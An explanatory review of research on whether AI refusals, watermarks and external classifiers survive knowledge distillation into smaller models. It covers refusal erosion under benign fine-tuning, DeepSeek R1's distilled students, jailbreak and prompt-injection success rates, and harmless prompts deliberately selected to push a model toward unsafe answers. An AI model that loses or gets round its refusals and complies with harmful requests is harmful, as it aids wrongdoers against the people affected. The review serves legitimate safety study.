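# Do safety behaviors and safeguards survive distillation into faster student models?

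## What is distillation, and where do a model's safeguards sit?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace its classical form to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Developers now use distillation for both image generators and the language models behind chatbots. The teacher often has safeguards. For example, it may refuse to help with a burglary, or leave a faint statistical mark in its text so that a detector can recognize it later. The student does not necessarily end up with the same protections. That depends on how it is trained to imitate the teacher, what it could already do, and where in the system each safeguard sits.

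### Why developers distill

"Faster" has two meanings here. A language model usually gets faster by having fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights), because each piece of text then takes less arithmetic. *PRIDE* (2026), a study of distillation for empathetic conversation, timed a teacher with 12 billion parameters at 23.5 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a single consumer graphics card. The student, with 1 billion parameters, ran at 142.5 tokens a second and needed 2.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 23.4.

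A distilled image model more often keeps its teacher's size but runs fewer times per picture. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that runs its network four times, while its teacher takes 40 steps. The report calls the results visually comparable, but supports this with side-by-side pictures rather than a score.

Distillation has benefits besides speed. *RAPID* (2026) lists privacy, cost and delay as reasons why hospitals, law firms and banks cannot simply run the largest open models. Distilling a small model can also cost far less than training one from scratch. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) puts the cost of extending a model family this way at under 20% of the cost of training the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which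 also accuses three rival laboratories of distilling Anthropic's models without permission.

But the teacher need not be bigger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes labs that train several specialist models of the same size, such as one for mathematics and another for code, and then distill them into one general model. In other cases, an earlier version of a model teaches a later one to restore abilities that further training had weakened.

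### How one language model imitates another

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it uses those probabilities to pick the next token. The simplest way to distill is to collect answers the teacher wrote and train the student to predict them token by token. This doesn't require access to the teacher's internals. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, by fine-tuning (further training) existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its large R1 model.

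A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can use those instead. The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher at one position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) · log [ q(a) / p(a) ]

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and only three tokens could open the reply.

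| First token | Teacher, q | Student, p | q · log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.529 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.104 |
| "The" | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.390 |

Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink that sum. A student that moved to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 would score about 0.017. A single written answer beginning with "Sorry" carries less information, because it shows which token came up but not how likely the others were. But *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that over enough sampled answers, the two methods train the student toward the same target.

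KL divergence is not symmetric. The same table gives 0.607 when the student's probabilities come first (reverse KL), and nearly all of that penalty comes from the 0.40 that the student assigns to "Sure". Forward KL, which puts the teacher's probabilities first, mainly penalizes a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher favors. Reverse KL penalizes it for favoring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. The difference matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two separate peaks and a student whose distribution can have only one. Forward KL spreads the student's distribution across both peaks and the gap between them, while reverse KL concentrates it near one peak.

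The exact formula may matter less than its prominence in the literature suggests. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced the formula with just +1 where the teacher gives a token more probability than the student does and −1 where it gives less, and training went almost the same way.

Developers also choose whose text the student trains on. In off-policy distillation, the text comes from the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. Thinking Machines compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy training is more like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

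When a student model trains only on text its teacher wrote, one early mistake can put it in a position it never saw in training, where another mistake is more likely. In the worst case, Song and Zheng note, the total error grows with the square of the text's length. Having the teacher give feedback on the student's own text only partly solves this, because even a capable teacher can give poor guidance once the student has gone badly off course.

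On-policy training can also take little compute. According to Qwen team figures cited by Thinking Machines, a student reached 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of single tokens, took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%.

Developers often use forward KL for off-policy training and reverse KL for on-policy training. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on this pairing. The pairing is a convention, and a developer can vary the source of the text and the formula separately.

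A teacher that declines the burglary request never starts writing a burglary plan, so its text contains no examples of stopping partway through one. Training on that text therefore doesn't teach a student to stop after it has begun "Sure, first..." On-policy training uses text the student writes, so it can correct the student at that point. This is one reason *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to transfer safety.

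Either way, training corrects the student only on the prompts in the training set. If those prompts are all arithmetic, the 0.90 probability that the teacher gives "Sorry" is never used. The student's reply to a would-be burglar then depends on how it behaved before distillation and on any side effects of the arithmetic training on its weights.

### How an image model works in fewer steps

Diffusion models, the usual image generators, start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of denoising steps. To train one, developers take a picture x, mix it with noise ε, and have the network work out how to undo the mixing. In flow matching, the formulation behind many recent generators, the mixture is

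z = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

so that t = 1 is pure noise and t = 0 is the clean picture. The network learns to predict the velocity, ε − x, which points from the picture towards the noise. Generation follows it backwards, from t = 1 to t = 0, as *TrajCFG* (2026) sets out. Take a single pixel with a true value of 0.8 and noise of −0.4. Halfway through, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Going back the remaining half means subtracting 0.5 × (−1.2), which gives 0.8 again.

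One step would be enough if the network could predict the picture perfectly, but it sees only the noisy mixture. Early on, many different pictures could lie behind that mixture, so the network's best prediction is an average of them, and jumping straight to it tends to produce a blur. Small steps solve this because each one narrows the possibilities before the network predicts again. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) ran two widely used models at their recommended settings, 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev, and ran the distilled students at four.

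The text prompt enters through guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided velocity = unprompted + ω · (prompted − unprompted)

If the unprompted prediction for a pixel is 0.2, the prompted one is 0.3 and the guidance scale ω is 3.5, the guided value is 0.55. Guidance scales only the gap between the two predictions, as *Guidance Is a Field, Not a Scalar* (2026) emphasizes. It also requires a second run of the network at every step, so *StepX-OPD* (2026) counts 80 network evaluations for 40 steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

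A few-step student typically begins as a copy of the teacher and then learns to take much larger steps. Methods differ in how they evaluate these steps. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes distribution matching, which adds noise to the student's picture and uses two networks to estimate which change would make the picture more probable. One network is the teacher, and the other is trained on the student's output. Where their estimates differ, training moves the student towards the teacher's estimate. Another family of methods, adversarial diffusion distillation, adds a training signal for realism.

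Students trained by adversarial distillation usually imitate the teacher's guided output and then run without separate guidance. Ziv and Sharif describe the guidance as "baked" into the weights. This saves the second run, but it also changes the prompted and unprompted predictions that many safety edits to image models work on.

Much of this training, for both text and images, uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a typical correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

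### Where safeguards sit

Some safeguards are in the model's weights, and refusal is the most familiar. In chat models, refusal depends to a surprising degree on a single direction in the model's internal activity. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed it in their teacher models by pushing that activity in the opposite direction (*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*). Concept erasure, which edits an image model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content, also changes the weights, as does unlearning, which trains a language model to stop showing chosen knowledge. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher already has these safeguards but may lose them during training. A student that starts from a different model has to learn them from the teacher's behavior, which it can do only if the training data brings that behavior out.

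Watermarks sit in a model's outputs. A text watermark typically biases the choice of tokens according to a secret key. The bias is too slight for a reader to notice, but a detector with the key can find it across a long passage. A student trained on watermarked text has the pattern in its training data, whether or not its developer has the key.

Other safeguards sit outside the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which it describes as "separate AI systems" that detect misuse and stop the main model from responding. Requests that they flag as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Another product, Claude Mythos 5, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted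 for selected customers, so the two products can give very different answers to a request for hacking help. Developers commonly layer safeguards in this way. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes them combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does not undo the rest.

Imitation cannot copy a safeguard that sits outside the teacher model, such as a separate filter. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, whether text, probabilities or predicted velocities, and the filter's weights play no part in producing them. A developer distilling its own model can query it without the filter, and the student then learns the unfiltered answers.

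An outsider who distills a model through a public service collects some traces of its filter. A flagged request returns a fallback answer or none, and a student trained on enough fallback answers might learn to give similar ones. But that behavior would be part of the student's weights, not a separate system that inspects each request, so whatever defeats the student's own refusals would defeat it too. Account monitoring transfers even less, since a student running on a private computer sends no traffic to the company that monitored its teacher. If the student is to have filters and monitoring, whoever deploys it has to add them.

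### What to compare the student with

A model's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests it carries out. Comparing the teacher's rate with the student's on the same requests can mislead, because it leaves out the student's rate before distillation. In an invented example, the teacher carries out 5% of the requests and the distilled student 30%, which suggests that distillation did serious damage. But if the student's starting checkpoint (its weights before distillation) carried out 60%, distillation halved the rate.

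Both comparisons are valid. A company replacing the expensive teacher with the cheap student needs to know the gap between the teacher's 5% and the student's 30%. Anyone studying the effect of distillation needs the change from 60% at the starting checkpoint to 30% afterward, which shows that the student gained part of a safeguard it had lacked. If the starting checkpoint had been at 8%, the gap with the teacher would be the same, but the student would have lost most of its working refusals. The first student needs more examples of refusal, while the second needs training that does less damage to its existing safeguards.

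The starting checkpoint also continues to influence the student during training. Many methods penalize the student for moving far from its original weights or behavior, so Di and colleagues propose treating the initial model as another teacher.

When a student loses its refusals, the teacher may not be the cause. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can erode refusals by itself, as Shang and colleagues recount from earlier research. Separating the two causes requires a control, which König and colleagues included in an experiment on subliminal learning, the passing of a teacher's trait through data with no visible connection to it. They trained some students on harmless answers from teachers whose refusals they had weakened, and control students on answers to the same prompts from the unaltered teachers. The Llama-2 control student had an attack success rate of 2%, compared with 1% for its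 teacher, and the Qwen2.5 control had 6%, compared with 4%. On 100 test prompts, those gaps amount to one or two replies, so a large rise in the other students would suggest that the weakened teacher was the cause rather than fine-tuning itself. König and colleagues do not report a separate score for the students before training, so the comparison with the starting checkpoint has to be inferred.

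Classifiers can also distort the comparison. If researchers test the teacher through a company's service, which includes classifiers, but test the student's weights directly, part of the safety gap comes from the classifiers. Such a test would make Fable 5 look safer than Mythos 5, even though their training doesn't differ.

In image models, a few-step student usually starts from the teacher's weights, so the two baselines are the same model and one comparison is enough. That comparison is possible only when the teacher is known, and the developers of FLUX Schnell, a popular four-step model, have not disclosed which model they distilled it from. Ziv and Sharif therefore distilled FLUX Dev themselves to get a FLUX student whose teacher they could test.

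## Do refusals survive distillation on harmless data?

Refusals often survive only in part. A chat model that refuses harmful requests tends to refuse fewer of them after distillation on everyday questions, even when every answer it trains on is harmless. The drop in refusal rate ranges from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text causes similar drops, so the teacher probably has little to do with most of the loss. These findings cover models that answer directly, while models that reason at length first need separate evidence.

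### Students that already refused

The most direct test comes from Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion one, a 9-billion Gemma into a 2-billion one and a 7-billion Qwen into a 3-billion one. Every student was already a safety-trained chat model, so it had refusals to lose. The training data was Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions with answers written by people, of which they used about 11,400 examples. They trained with LoRA and gave equal weight to two goals:

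loss = ½ · [−log p(y | x)] + ½ · KL(q ‖ p)

The first half trains the student on the human answer y to a prompt x. The second half is the forward KL between the teacher's probabilities q and the student's probabilities p.

The experiment varied the form of the prompt x. Chatbot software wraps each question in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Budathoki and colleagues trained each student once with these markers and once with the same questions as plain text under the headings "Instruction" and "Response". Both versions use the same formula, but every probability in it depends on x, so training adjusts the student's behavior in the format used for training. They ran all the main tests with the chat template, which a deployed chatbot would also use.

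The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The fine-tuned students trained on the same human answers without a teacher.

| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned, plain | Distilled, plain | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
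| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Distillation with the chat template raised all six rates. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench more than tripled, and so did Llama's on HarmBench. After distillation with plain text, the students' rates mostly stayed within about three points of their starting values.

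The exception is Llama's jump from 12.2% to 29.8% on HarmBench, which looks like an erratic result. The jump disappeared with reverse KL (12.6%) and with a mix of forward and reverse KL (12.5%). The researchers averaged SORRY-Bench results over three random seeds but mention no repeats for HarmBench. The fine-tuned Gemma's 28.7% in plain text is also uncertain, since an appendix gives 17.8% for the same model.

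Plain-text training protects refusals mainly for people who use the normal chat interface, and anyone who runs an open-weight student can choose another format. When Budathoki and colleagues put the harmful requests in plain text too, the students trained on plain text complied much more often than their starting checkpoints. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's compliance rate rose from 20% to 41%, Llama's from 35% to 51% and Qwen's from 45% to 58%. These students also learned less than those trained in chat format. Llama's average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 after plain-text distillation, compared with 29.0 after chat distillation.

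The researchers also gave the teacher and student different templates and concluded that the student's template is the main driver, but their results better fit an effect that depends on both templates. When only the student used the chat template, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3%, barely above its starting point. It reached 51.4% only when both used it. This is puzzling because half of the loss comes from training on human answers, and training on those answers in the chat format without a teacher raised Gemma's rate to 53.2%. Perhaps a teacher using a different format made it harder for the student to learn from those answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

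### A medical student with few refusals to lose

Jahan and Sun (2025) report a more alarming result in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and used 25,000 of the answers to train a Llama-3 8B student with LoRA. This cost about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama, and counted how often each model failed to refuse. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, judged whether each reply was unsafe.

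| Model | Failed to refuse | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3 8B, untuned | 78% | 46% |
| Distilled student | 94% | 86% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers through distillation while safety collapses. The gap between 14% and 94% shows that the student didn't acquire its teacher's refusals. But "collapse" suggests that the student once had them, whereas the untuned Llama refused only 11 of the 50 requests, compared with 3 for the student.

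The teacher's figures are also hard to reconcile. Meditron failed to refuse 7 requests, but the classifier marked 33 of its replies as unsafe, so at least 26 replies counted as both refusals and unsafe. One published example shows how this could happen. When asked how to fake a heart attack, Meditron replied that it is possible but unethical, which is more a warning than a refusal. With a 66% violation rate, the teacher also had limited safety behavior to pass on.

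The rise in unsafe replies is better supported. On 5,000 machine-generated harmful prompts, the student gave unsafe replies to 65%, compared with 49% for the teacher and 48% for the untuned model. Lost refusals can't explain the whole increase. In the 50-prompt test, the student gave 20 more unsafe replies than the untuned Llama, which had refused only 11 requests. At least nine of the extra unsafe replies therefore went to requests that the untuned model had answered. Training on thousands of medical answers may have made the student better at giving complete, usable answers.

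Jahan and Sun didn't train a control student on medical answers from another source, such as the reference answers in the same datasets, so their experiment can't show whether Meditron's answers caused the damage or whether any medical question-and-answer training would have.

### What changes inside the student

A student that stops refusing may no longer detect harmful requests, or it may detect them and answer anyway. Researchers can look for evidence of which happened in the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activity on which refusal largely depends. Budathoki and colleagues computed it by averaging a model's activity over harmful prompts, subtracting the average over harmless ones and scaling the result to length 1. They then measured how closely each distilled student's direction matched the original, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

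After plain-text distillation, the match was between 0.97 and 0.99. After chat distillation, it fell to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction also shrank by about half in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama.

To check that the direction affects behavior, they altered it in a small test with 40 harmful requests. Removing it from the chat-distilled students raised the attack success rate from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. Llama's rate fell, but partly because its replies became incoherent. Adding the original direction to the plain-text students lowered all three rates to between 0% and 5%. They didn't try adding it to the chat-distilled students, which had lost the most, so it is unclear whether this would repair them.

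A larger fine-tuning study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), locates the change more precisely. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. On each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

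At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared at the final marker of the chat template, just before the reply begins. There, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models that kept their refusals. A weakened model therefore still contains the information that a request to rob a bank is harmful, but less of it is readable at the point where the model generates its first word. Cao and colleagues found that this shift is closely correlated with the loss of refusals, but they don't claim that it causes the loss.

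Repair experiments also suggest that a model that has stopped refusing can still recognize harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a safety-trained Llama on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate against it from 0% to 60%. Making the damaged model begin its replies with "I'm sorry" cut the rate to 2% without further training, and training on ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. Such small repairs would be unlikely to work if the model had forgotten what a harmful request looks like. Copying final-layer activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one also recovered 97% of the preference for refusal words, but this is weaker evidence because a model does very little computation after its final layer.

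### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The simplest explanation is that a teacher's answers to harmless questions contain no refusals to imitate. For a student that rarely refuses to begin with, like the medical one, this is enough to explain why it rarely refuses after distillation. Adding dangerous prompts doesn't always fix this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's answers to jailbreak prompts made the students easier to jailbreak.

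A lack of refusal examples can't fully explain why a student that already refuses would stop. Cao and colleagues trained some models on grade-school math problems and others on medical exam questions, neither of which gives a model practice in refusing. These models mostly kept their refusals, except for one trained on math. Training on Alpaca or Dolly, two sets of general instructions, raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points in each case. The medical finding suggests that much of Jahan and Sun's result came from their student's starting checkpoint, although Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 examples per model.

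A model loses an existing refusal only if training changes the weights that produce it. Training on general instruction data makes the model more likely to start helping at once. The weight changes that have this effect when a user asks for a recipe can also have it when a user asks for a burglary plan. If "Sure" becomes a more likely first word than "Sorry", the rest of the reply tends to comply as well. Training on math problems may weaken refusals less because it changes how the model begins its replies in a narrower range of cases.

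The best evidence for this kind of drift comes from an experiment that held the questions fixed and changed only the wording of the answers. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-chat rewrite the answers in the Dolly dataset in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten version. Before training, the model gave safe replies to 99.8% of harmful requests. This fell to 81.7% after training on the original answers, but only to 96.4% after training on the rewritten ones. When the researchers added text designed to defeat refusals, the starting rate of 88.9% fell to 26.5% with the original answers and 72.7% with the rewritten ones. Both versions gave the model the same amount of practice in refusing, but the model was already likely to produce its own wording, so learning it presumably required smaller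 changes to the weights.

Limiting how much training can change the model's weights also helps, up to a point. Guo and colleagues trained a standard Llama-3.1-8B chat model on 100 Alpaca examples. Its attack success rate rose from 6% to 75% when they updated every weight, but fell to 2% when they used LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the rate with LoRA had reached 45%. LoRA seems to delay the damage more than prevent it, which is relevant because Budathoki and colleagues and Jahan and Sun both used it.

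Some harmless examples make a model less safe than others do. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a model as its own teacher. Over many rounds, the teacher copy saw an extra remark, such as "Excellent", and the student copy learned to give the same answers without it. In preliminary tests, randomly generated harmless prompts did not make the model less safe. The researchers then picked harmless prompts whose training updates would push the model towards unsafe answers. With those prompts, the compliance rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 53% in on-policy training and to 83% in off-policy training. Ordinary developers wouldn't select data this way, but the result shows that reading a dataset for harmful content can't establish that it is safe to train on.

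The prompt format determines where the drift shows up. If a student trains with the same markers that surround real users' requests, the changes affect the point at which it normally decides whether to refuse. Plain-text training has little effect on that point, which would explain why the refusal direction barely changed in students trained that way. Their poor results on plain-text requests suggest that those students also drifted, but in a format that the standard tests don't cover. So the template seems to spread or contain the effects of drift rather than act as a separate cause.

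### Does the teacher add to the damage?

Mostly not, in Budathoki and colleagues' comparison. With the chat template, the distilled and fine-tuned students were within about two points of each other on SORRY-Bench for all three model families. On HarmBench, distillation was worse by 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma, and slightly better for Qwen. With reverse KL, the excess shrank to about 4 points for both Llama and Gemma. (Two other benchmarks are hard to use for this purpose, because some of the fine-tuning scores appear to be fractions in a table of percentages.)

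This control has a weakness, because half of the distilled student's training came from the same human answers as the fine-tuned student's. An appendix also describes the teachers as fine-tuned models. If the teachers were fine-tuned on Dolly, their probabilities would resemble its answers, and the two kinds of student would learn nearly the same thing. The fine-tuned teachers also may not have been safe, since fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Gemma in the chat format raised its own SORRY-Bench rate from 12% to 46%.

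Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, separated the two conditions more cleanly by training small models on identical Alpaca prompts, with answers from a chosen teacher in one condition and the dataset's own answers in the other. Distillation preserved slightly fewer refusals than training on the dataset's answers, by a few points, when the original model declined reliably, but the conditions did not differ when it was inconsistent. "Refusal" here means choosing "unknown" on a multiple-choice test of social bias when the question gives too little information, so the result may not apply to requests for dangerous help. Rath describes the dataset's answers as human-written, but Yang and colleagues trace Alpaca to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so the control was closer to distillation from a different teacher.

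In Rath's study, rerunning one of the untrained models with different random sampling changed up to 27% of its "unknown" answers into stereotyped ones, so a change of a few points in a single run may mean very little.

Some evidence suggests that training on a teacher's wording does more harm than training on the student's own. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on correct answers written either by a 70-billion-parameter Llama or by the models themselves. When the task was following instructions, the larger model's answers improved performance on that task more but caused more loss of other abilities. Reinforcement learning on the model's own new answers caused little loss on any task. The study included two safety tests, but its main comparison averages their results with those for math and general knowledge, so it doesn't isolate the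 effect on refusals.

Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning caused much less forgetting if the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data. On-policy distillation, which uses the student's own text throughout, might therefore cause less forgetting, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues' on-policy students lost refusals too. A cleaner test would start from one safety-trained chat model, train copies on human, teacher and self-written answers to the same harmless prompts, and give each copy the same harmful requests over several runs.

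## Are open-weight distilled reasoning models less safe?

Open-weight distilled reasoning models are often less safe than ordinary chat models of the same size, but distillation is only part of the cause. The best-studied examples are six students of DeepSeek's R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 and the students in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Five of the six began as raw pretrained models, which probably refused few requests even before distillation. The sixth began as a safety-trained chat model, and its safeguards got weaker on most tests.

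### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes plain off-policy distillation. DeepSeek trained each student on about 800,000 written examples, making two or three passes over the set. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the students had no reinforcement learning stage afterwards.

Nearly four-fifths of the examples were reasoning problems, mostly math and code, and DeepSeek kept only those that reached a correct answer. The remaining 178,000 or so covered general tasks, with some from the training data of V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek's description of these general examples mentions writing, factual questions and translation, but not refusals.

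The students also missed R1's main safety training. They learned from reasoning examples that DeepSeek produced with an intermediate checkpoint of R1. Between that checkpoint and the public release, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmless replies, using a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

### How safe was R1 itself?

Even the finished R1 had limited safety behavior in its weights. DeepSeek tested it on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which wrap a request in text designed to defeat refusals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies for R1 and V3.

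| Model | Plain questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 |

The risk control is an external filter in DeepSeek's online service. A keyword list flags suspicious conversations, V3 checks the flagged ones against written safety standards, and the service can then withdraw the reply. With the filter on, the service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak attempts. The downloadable version of R1 doesn't include this filter, and the distilled student models didn't have it either.

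R1 and V3 were built from the same pretrained model, yet R1 gave more than twice as many unsafe replies to jailbreaks as V3 did. Training R1 to reason may have contributed, but the two models' later training differed in too many ways for this comparison to show whether it did.

### The student that began as a chat model

DeepSeek's list of starting checkpoints includes only one chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which became the 70-billion-parameter student. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, February 2025) compared that student with Llama 3.3 and R1, so it provides a valid before-and-after comparison. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model stayed safe. For jailbreaks and prompt injections (inputs that try to override the model's instructions), this is 100 minus the attack success rate.

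| Test | Llama 3.3 (before) | Student (after) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, harmful requests of many kinds | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code-running tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 17.9 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Prompt injections | 74.9 | 61.0 | 59.8 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation lowered safety in every test, but their jailbreak results contradict this. Jailbreaks succeeded about 82% of the time against Llama 3.3 and about 75% of the time against the student. Two of the declines are small, amounting to 8 of 200 phishing conversations and about 18 of 377 cyberattack requests. The 27-point drop on the code tool is much harder to attribute to chance, as is the 7-point drop on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts.

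On phishing, jailbreaks and prompt injections, the student scored within about a point of R1. It may have picked up its teacher's behavior on these tests, including where that behavior was an improvement. On AIR-Bench and the code tool, it did worse than both other models, which imitation alone can't explain. Those results look more like the decline in safety that harmless fine-tuning causes in ordinary chat models, as Zhou and colleagues also suspect. They had no control student, so they couldn't separate the effects of imitation from those of fine-tuning.

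The student's unsafe replies were also more useful to a wrongdoer, which a count of unsafe replies doesn't measure. Zhou and colleagues took the AIR-Bench requests that both models had answered unsafely and had two scoring models rate how helpful each reply was. The student's replies scored higher and tended to be more detailed and better organized.

### The students that began as raw models

In March 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecom company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese using the CHiSafetyBench benchmark (*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). Its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can identify risky content, and its open questions test whether the model declines risky requests. Some categories, such as separatism, overlap with political censorship, which is different from refusing dangerous requests.

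The researchers compared each student with a chat model of the same size and family. Each cell below lists the chat model's percentage first and the student's second.

| Student | Actual starting checkpoint | Identified the risk | Declined | Gave a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math, raw | 51.5 vs 54.4 | 59.0 vs 59.0 | 15.8 vs 7.1 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, raw | 70.0 vs 66.5 | 64.2 vs 60.5 | 7.1 vs 3.0 |
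| 8B | Llama 3.1, raw | 69.2 vs 76.5 | 60.7 vs 59.4 | 3.7 vs 3.0 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5, raw | 91.6 vs 81.9 | 63.9 vs 59.4 | 0.0 vs 1.3 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5, raw | 87.7 vs 82.1 | 63.7 vs 62.9 | 0.0 vs 0.9 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3, chat | 87.4 vs 82.6 | 52.5 vs 55.1 | 6.9 vs 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the chat models as the students "before distillation". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this is correct only for the last row. In the other five rows, the chat model and the student were trained separately from the same family of pretrained models, and only the chat model went through its developer's safety training. These rows can still help someone decide whether to replace a chat model with a student, but they don't show how much distillation reduced safety.

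The results in the valid row are mixed. After distillation, the 70B model was worse at identifying risky content, particularly discrimination, where its accuracy fell by 14 points. But it declined slightly more requests and gave half as many harmful replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's training data made up for a shortage of Chinese in Llama's earlier training. If so, the improvement may reflect better Chinese ability as much as better safety.

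The students that started from raw pretrained models refused 59% to 63% of the risky requests, almost as many as the chat models did. Raw models mainly continue text and haven't been taught when to refuse, so these students probably learned many of their refusals during distillation. However, the study did not test the raw models themselves, which may already have had some tendency to refuse. Tsatsos describes earlier research that found some of the internal structure behind refusals in models with no chat training.

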